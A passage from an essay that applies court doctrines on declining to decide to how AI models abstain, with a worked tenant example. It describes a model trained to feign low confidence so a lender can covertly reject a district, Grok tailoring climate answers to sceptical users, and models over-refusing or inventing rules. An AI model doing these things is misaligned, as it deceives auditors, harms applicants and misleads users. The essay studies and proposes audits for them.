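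Erik Jones and colleagues found this pattern in real data in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2021). Across five image and text datasets, more abstention raised average accuracy but could widen the accuracy gaps between groups, and it sometimes lowered a group's accuracy. The problem was worst where the model relied on a misleading shortcut, like the missing timesheets. When the researchers first trained models to be about equally accurate for every group without abstaining, abstention helped every group. The agency should therefore deal with the timesheets before it sets a threshold.

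### Pretending to be uncertain

An operator can also create this inequality on purpose. Suppose a lender wants to avoid a district but cannot legally say so. Its model is right 95% of the time about whether applicants there will repay. The lender trains the model to make the same predictions but to report only 60% confidence for that district, below the 80% threshold for making a decision. The lender then tells each applicant that the system could not reach a decision and that the file needs manual review. If nobody reviews the files, the lender has turned down all these applicants without recording a rejection. Like the Justices in their first order in *Naim*, the lender says it cannot decide for lack of information when it has the information it needs.

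Rabanser, Papernot and colleagues showed in *Confidential Guardian* (2025) that developers can train a model to do this while keeping its predictions accurate. To catch it, they proposed that an auditor test the model on cases with known outcomes and check its calibration. If predictions made with 60% confidence are right 95% of the time in one district, something is suppressing the confidence there. The lender might show the auditor a well-calibrated model and use a different one on customers, so the method includes a cryptographic proof that the scores came from the model in use. The proof doesn't reveal how that model works.

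The audit needs enough cases from the district, and a lender that has never lent there has no repayment records. Poor calibration also doesn't prove intent, because a model trained on few applicants from a district may produce confidence scores that are too low. A regulator could still order the lender to fix the scores without proving why they were wrong.

### Reasons, paired tests, published rates and appeals

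The Oversight Board recommends that companies tell users when a law, a company policy or government pressure has affected an output, and identify which one. A reliable notice has to come from the company's own records, such as a log of which filter blocked the request, because a model's own explanation can be invented, as the rule about world leaders was. If a model learned its caution from the training data, the company may have no record of a reason to report. Stated reasons are still useful because people can test them. The flyer about King Charles disproved the rule Claude had stated when it declined the one about Erdoğan.

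Paired tests do not depend on anyone's explanation, and they are easy enough to run that the Board could collect 13,524 responses. Their main limit is that they find only differences testers think to look for. Their results also go out of date with each release. Timoneda compared two versions of Grok and found that the newer one had stopped agreeing with liberal users about abortion but still agreed with conservatives. Its average position had barely moved, so a test of that average would have missed the change.

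Published rates cover real use instead of invented requests, but the Roberts Court figures show that such rates can mislead without the number of requests from each side. A developer would need to report how many requests it received on each subject, how many the model declined, and how often the model's answers were wrong when they could be checked publicly. A developer could sort millions of requests more easily than Johnson could sort thousands of petitions, because software can do much of the work. The Board's automated classifiers agreed with human reviewers 97% of the time on whether a response was a refusal. Reporting rates by group is harder because the developer would have to know or infer each user's politics or ethnicity, which many users would reasonably object to.

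None of these methods gets an answer for a person the model has wrongly turned away, but an appeal can if it goes to a different decision-maker. A plaintiff can take a federal trial judge's dismissal to an appeals court, whereas Han Say Naim could only ask the same Justices to reconsider. Most chatbot users can rephrase the question or try another model. That is often enough for someone who wants a limerick, but it doesn't help someone whose loan application is stuck in one lender's system.

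Appeals also miss people who don't file them. In Michigan, reviewers eventually reversed about 70% of more than 60,000 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. People are probably even less likely to challenge an abstention, because "we could not reach a decision" doesn't sound like something they can appeal. An operator can reach some of these people by having a human decide a random sample of the cases the model declined, whether or not anyone complained.

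## Which judicial rules carry over to models

Courts give four main reasons for declining to decide: they lack the knowledge, they lack the authority, they want to protect public trust, or they need the time for other cases. Each reason depends on some feature of courts, and a rule based on it makes sense for a model only if the model shares that feature.

### Limits of knowledge

Federal judges depend on the opposing parties for evidence, but a chatbot can ask the user a question or search for a document in seconds. The rule against deciding on too few facts carries over to models, but the usual remedy changes from dismissing the case to asking for the missing fact. Agency law, which covers people who act on someone else's behalf, is a closer parallel than court procedure. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* that agents sometimes have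 a duty to seek clarification from the person they work for.

A chatbot also usually gets only one side of a dispute, which puts it at a disadvantage compared with a judge. A judge who hears a tenant's account of a stained carpet will also hear the landlord's, and each has a reason to point out gaps in the other's story. A tenant talking to a chatbot may not mention that the carpet also has cigarette burns, and nobody else in the conversation will.

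The Supreme Court dismissed *United States v. Johnson* because one side controlled the whole lawsuit. Nearly every conversation with a chatbot would fail the same test, but courts have to be strict about this because their rulings bind people. When a tenant asks a chatbot about a dispute, the answer doesn't bind the landlord, so the model only needs to ask what the landlord would say and make clear that it has heard only one account.

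### Limits of authority

The justiciability doctrines exist partly to stop unelected judges from supervising the rest of government. A chatbot's answer isn't binding on anyone, so several of these doctrines aren't useful for models. Someone who is merely curious about a drug rule has no standing to challenge it in court, but can reasonably expect a chatbot to explain it. The same goes for questions about disputes that have ended and laws that nobody has passed yet.

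The political question doctrine carries over, although no constitution requires models to follow it. A model should leave contested political choices to voters because neither it nor its developer has any public authority to make them. In *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, McMullan and Frazier (2026) note that the documents setting out models' values do not come from a democratic process, and that no independent outside body settles disputes about what they mean. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) describes private companies that set norms for speech and access on a massive scale as having "power without recognized authorship".

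A model that issued binding rulings would have even less claim to authority. *Judge AI* (2026), a case study of language models as judges, suggests that models may be suitable only where rules apply mechanically and a social consensus supports applying them that way. Because that consensus can end, the paper argues that human judges should keep ultimate control.

### Public trust and scarce time

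Courts can't enforce their own rulings, so they rely on the losing side to obey. A developer relies on customers, and a model that stays silent to keep them happy mainly serves the company. Timoneda expected systems to take firm positions where developers risk little by allowing it because the evidence is strong or a moral norm is settled. The results mostly matched this expectation. Every system except Gemma consistently took a position on climate change, and none declined to answer about Nazism. But Grok moved away from the scientific consensus on climate change when users said they were sceptics, which may please those users but misinforms them.

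The early judges worried that readers would give an informal opinion too much weight. That worry does carry over to models, and developers can address it by having a model show how well supported each answer is.

Saving time is rarely a good reason for a model to abstain. The Supreme Court hears about seventy cases a year, whereas a developer can run thousands of copies of a model at once. Time is scarce for the people who receive the questions that models pass on, such as a radiologist who can read only 40 X-rays a day. Rules for saving time should therefore govern which questions a system passes on to them.

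### Precedent, scale and the status quo

A chatbot's answers set no precedent, but it can repeat the same mistake to many people. If a model has learned a rule about rental deposits incorrectly and 100,000 tenants ask about it, most of them may get the same wrong answer. Wording each answer narrowly does little to contain such a mistake, so developers have to find it by testing and correct the model.

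Precedent helps people with similar cases get similar rulings, but nothing guarantees that a model will treat similar cases alike. *Not ready for the bench* (2025) found that changing the format of a question about legal interpretation could lead a model to a wildly different conclusion. Two tenants with the same lease could get opposite answers because they phrased their questions differently. Developers can reword a question several times and treat a changed answer as a sign of low confidence.

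The consequences are also less clear when a model declines than when a court does. The Supreme Court's dismissal of the mifepristone case predictably left the FDA's rules in force. But if a chatbot abstains, the tenant may give up, write to the landlord anyway, or ask another chatbot that guesses. To set a realistic penalty for abstaining, developers would have to find out what users usually do next.

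### Interpretive rules for ambiguous principles

Researchers have begun to borrow legal methods for AI alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people intend. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) begins with an example in which GPT-4 was told that it was controlling a lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. An earlier passenger had mentioned a deadly virus and a lockdown. When a couple asked for the lobby, the model decided to lock them in to keep them safe. Its reading of the rule was plausible, but it never established whether it had the authority to make that decision.

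For their main experiment, He and colleagues adapted 56 rules from the 2023 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Five open models judged whether chatbot responses in real conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations.

Courts use canons, which are standard rules for reading legal texts, to limit such disagreement. The researchers turned these canons into 12 instructions, such as to read a rule narrowly or in light of its purpose. They tested the instructions on the five most disputed rules and 5,000 conversations. Disagreement was at or near its highest when the models had no instruction, though some instructions reduced it for one rule and not for another.

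He and colleagues also had a model rewrite ambiguous rules. They measured disagreement by entropy,

*H* = −Σ *P(y)* log₂ *P(y)*

where *P(y)* is the share of readings that reach judgment *y*. For a yes-or-no judgment, *H* is 0 if all readings agree and 1 if they split evenly. With 12 readings, a single dissenter gives about 0.41. A rule to "minimize overall threats to humanity" started at an average of 0.413. After the model changed it to a rule about prioritising actions that reduce global risks and harm, the average fell to 0.033.

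Some of this agreement probably came from changing what the rules require. One rule originally said that a response must "discourage and oppose" torture, but the revised version said only that a response must not "promote or condone" it. A soup recipe clearly obeys the revised rule, but it is hard to say whether it obeys the original. Most of the seven people who reviewed the revisions saw no substantial change in meaning. He and colleagues acknowledge that consistent judgments may still differ from what the rule's author intended.

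Besides trying to reduce disagreement about what a policy means, developers could use it to decide when a model should abstain. If several reasonable readings of the policy lead to different conclusions about whether the model should answer, the policy may not settle the matter. A person could then decide that case and clarify the rule.

### Models as judges

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2025) argues that models already act much like judges. Both extend patterns to new cases, judges from past rulings and models from their training data. When those patterns allow several results, judges turn to values such as fairness, and developers use further training to instil similar values in models.

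Caputo matches two legal theories to two training methods. In Ronald Dworkin's theory, judges use principles to interpret past cases. This resembles Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of having a model criticise and revise its outputs against written principles. Cass Sunstein's account of law as reasoning from case to case resembles case-based alignment, in which a model learns from examples that people have decided.

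The essay proposes combining the two methods. Members of the public would choose principles, a model would generate borderline cases, and people would decide those cases and give reasons. If people with different principles chose the same result, developers could train on it without settling the disagreement about principles. This could also work for rules on abstention. For example, people could decide whether a chatbot should give its view on a referendum to a student who wants to practise debating. Caputo says that experiments are needed to find out which proposals work.

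Training data are a poor substitute for precedent, however. A precedent has authority because a court with the power to decide the case ruled on it. Developers train models on nearly all the text they can get, including the losing side's arguments and web pages claiming that income tax is unconstitutional. Caputo's simplified picture of judging also begins with a judge who already has a case, so it leaves out whether the judge should take it.

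Darmon and Reed, in *Courts for AI Constitutions*, suggest that AI companies set up internal courts to interpret their models' rules. If the rulings were published, users could learn in advance when a model will decline. But the company would still control how much the court mattered. Dorf on Law's *What SCOTUS Could Learn From the New Constitution for Claude* (2026) notes that Meta's Oversight Board, once called the Supreme Court of Facebook, became less important after Meta largely abandoned content moderation.

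A search of research papers and the wider web found no work that applies justiciability to AI models. The closest studies each cover one ground for declining. Afane and colleagues tested whether models notice missing facts. Nanda and colleagues proposed that systems report unresolved conflicts between treaties, and they would extend this approach to conflicting clinical guidelines.

### An ordered test

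The rules that carry over come from separate doctrines and methods, but they can be combined into one test. No experiment has yet evaluated that test as a whole. The system first splits a request into questions, then applies these steps to each one.

1. Whose question is it? Withhold a verdict on any part that belongs to the user, voters or an official, as under the political question doctrine.
2. Are the facts in? Look for gaps that could change the answer, as courts do for ripeness and SPEC does with its checklist.
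3. Does an answer exist? If the sources conflict and nothing ranks them, describe the conflict, as in a non liquet.
4. Is confidence above the threshold? Apply Chow's rule, with a threshold that held-out data support.
5. What does waiting cost? Consider hardship to this user, as in *Abbott*, and any step that the user could later reverse.
6. What narrower answer is available? Try a conditional answer or a set of possible answers, in the spirit of the *Ashwander* rules.
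7. Who receives the question? Name someone who can take it, as in certification and learning to defer.
8. What reason does the user get? State the actual ground for declining, in a form that paired tests can check.

A question that passes the first four steps gets a full answer. If it fails any of them, the remaining steps determine what the user gets instead.

Confidence comes fourth because a model can be confident about a question it shouldn't decide or, as in the Colorado experiment, about a file that lacks a crucial fact. In an emergency, such as when a user describes sudden chest pain, the model should first consider the harm waiting could do.

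### A tenant's two questions

Suppose a tenant tells a model that the landlord is keeping a deposit to pay for carpet cleaning. The tenant asks whether this is allowed and whether rent control (a legal limit on rents) is right, but hasn't shown the model the lease.

In this imaginary city, a landlord may keep a deposit to pay for cleaning only if the lease has a cleaning clause, and 60% of leases do. Once told whether the lease has the clause, the model assigns a 95% probability to its legal conclusion. The tenant has a 75% chance of finding the lease. As in earlier examples, the penalty is 10 for an error, 2 for abstaining and 1 for asking a question.

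The deposit question passes step 1, because legal information helps the tenant make a decision that is theirs to make. Licensing laws could complicate this. Nippon Life, an insurance company, has sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT practised law without a licence when it drafted court filings for a user. According to Best Law Firms' *Chatbots Open a Legal Can of Worms Over Liability, Ethics and Procedure*, OpenAI replied that ChatGPT is a tool and not a person.

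The question fails step 2 because the lease is missing. It passes step 3 because the law determines the answer with or without the clause. At step 4, the model's confidence in "yes, the landlord can keep it" is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.59, well below the threshold of 0.8. The table compares the options.

| Output | Calculation | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes, the landlord can keep it" | 0.41 × 10 | 4.1 |
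| Abstain | 2 | 2.0 |
| Ask for the lease, then answer if the tenant finds it | 1 + 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 2 | 1.9 |
| "Only if your lease has a cleaning clause" | 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 2 | 0.9 |

The conditional answer is best if the tenant can read the lease correctly. If tenants misread such clauses more than about 15% of the time, the model should ask for the clause's wording instead.

Now suppose the tenant must object in writing within 14 days and has four days left. Missing the deadline carries a 41% chance of losing a good claim, for an expected penalty of 4.1. A needless letter has a penalty of 0.5, so the expected penalty for sending a letter now is about 0.3. The model should therefore start with the letter.

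At step 1, the model should separate the effects of rent control from the question of how to weigh them. Suppose it is 90% sure that rent control holds down rents for people already in their homes, and 65% sure that it reduces new building. It can assert the first effect and describe the evidence on the second as uncertain. How to weigh current tenants against people still looking for a home is a choice for voters, including the one asking, even if the model might call rent control a mistake with 85% confidence when made to choose.

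The output could read: "I'd send your landlord a written objection today, because you have four days left. The landlord can probably keep the deposit if your lease has a cleaning clause, but probably not otherwise. I can't tell which applies without seeing the lease. If you've lost it, the city's tenant advice office can help you get a copy. Rent control usually holds down rents for people already in their homes, but its effect on new building is less certain. Whether that tradeoff is worth it depends on what you value, and I don't take sides."

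A system that used only a confidence threshold of 0.8 would do worse on both questions. It would give no information about the deposit and state that rent control is a mistake.

### Whether the steps are too rigid

People bring a far wider range of requests to chatbots than to courts, and fixed rules can produce bad results. *Blind Refusal* (2026) tested models from seven families on requests for help getting around unjust, absurd or illegitimate rules. The models declined 75% of the time, even when they discussed what was wrong with the rule. These were refusals rather than abstentions, but a model could apply the ordered test just as mechanically.

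According to Afane and colleagues, early legal software followed fixed steps, storing each legal requirement as a branch in a decision tree and deferring when a required fact was missing. This worked well for simple tests, such as twenty weeks of employment, but not for vague standards such as "good cause".

The ordered test fixes the questions but not the answers, so it leaves more room for judgement than a decision tree does, which helps only if the model's judgement is good. *Judicial Requirements for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) concluded that AI systems still had significant trouble with tasks that require discretion and reasons others can check.

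Small errors could also add up. If each of the first four steps wrongly stops 5% of the questions that deserve a full answer, and the errors are independent, 0.95⁴, or about 81%, get through. The other 19% would be over-abstention. The narrower answers in step 6 reduce the harm, because a wrongly stopped question can still get a useful reply.

To measure this, researchers could write requests that fail exactly one step and pair each with a version that fails none. Some could come from the benchmark by Kirichenko and colleagues, which includes questions with missing details and questions of opinion. The researchers would then score the full answers, the abstentions and the stated reasons separately, and compare the results with those of a confidence threshold alone.

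### Whether legal ideas add anything to decision theory

With enough penalties, a developer could write every step of the test as a calculation of expected penalties, and the deposit table seems to support reading the test that way. But Chow's rule in its usual form can't express step 1, because under it a model that is certain always answers.

To keep a certain model from giving a verdict on rent control, a developer would have to add a penalty *k* for giving any verdict, right or wrong. The model would then answer only when

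(1 − *p*) × 10 + *k* ≤ 2

and if *k* is above 2, it never answers, even when *p* is 1. The formula works, but it doesn't say which questions should carry the extra penalty or who may decide that. Courts have argued over those matters for two centuries. Their experience suggests, for example, that a decider should not settle who has authority by assuming the answer to the disputed question, as the appeals court did in *Zivotofsky*.

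Models don't need the legal names for these rules. A tenant learns more from "I haven't seen your lease" than from "your question isn't ripe". The names can also make a company's policy sound more authoritative than it is, as they would if a chatbot called rent control "non-justiciable" and so presented its developer's choice as a legal rule. McMullan and Frazier observe that even the word "constitution" gives a company's document a certain solemnity.
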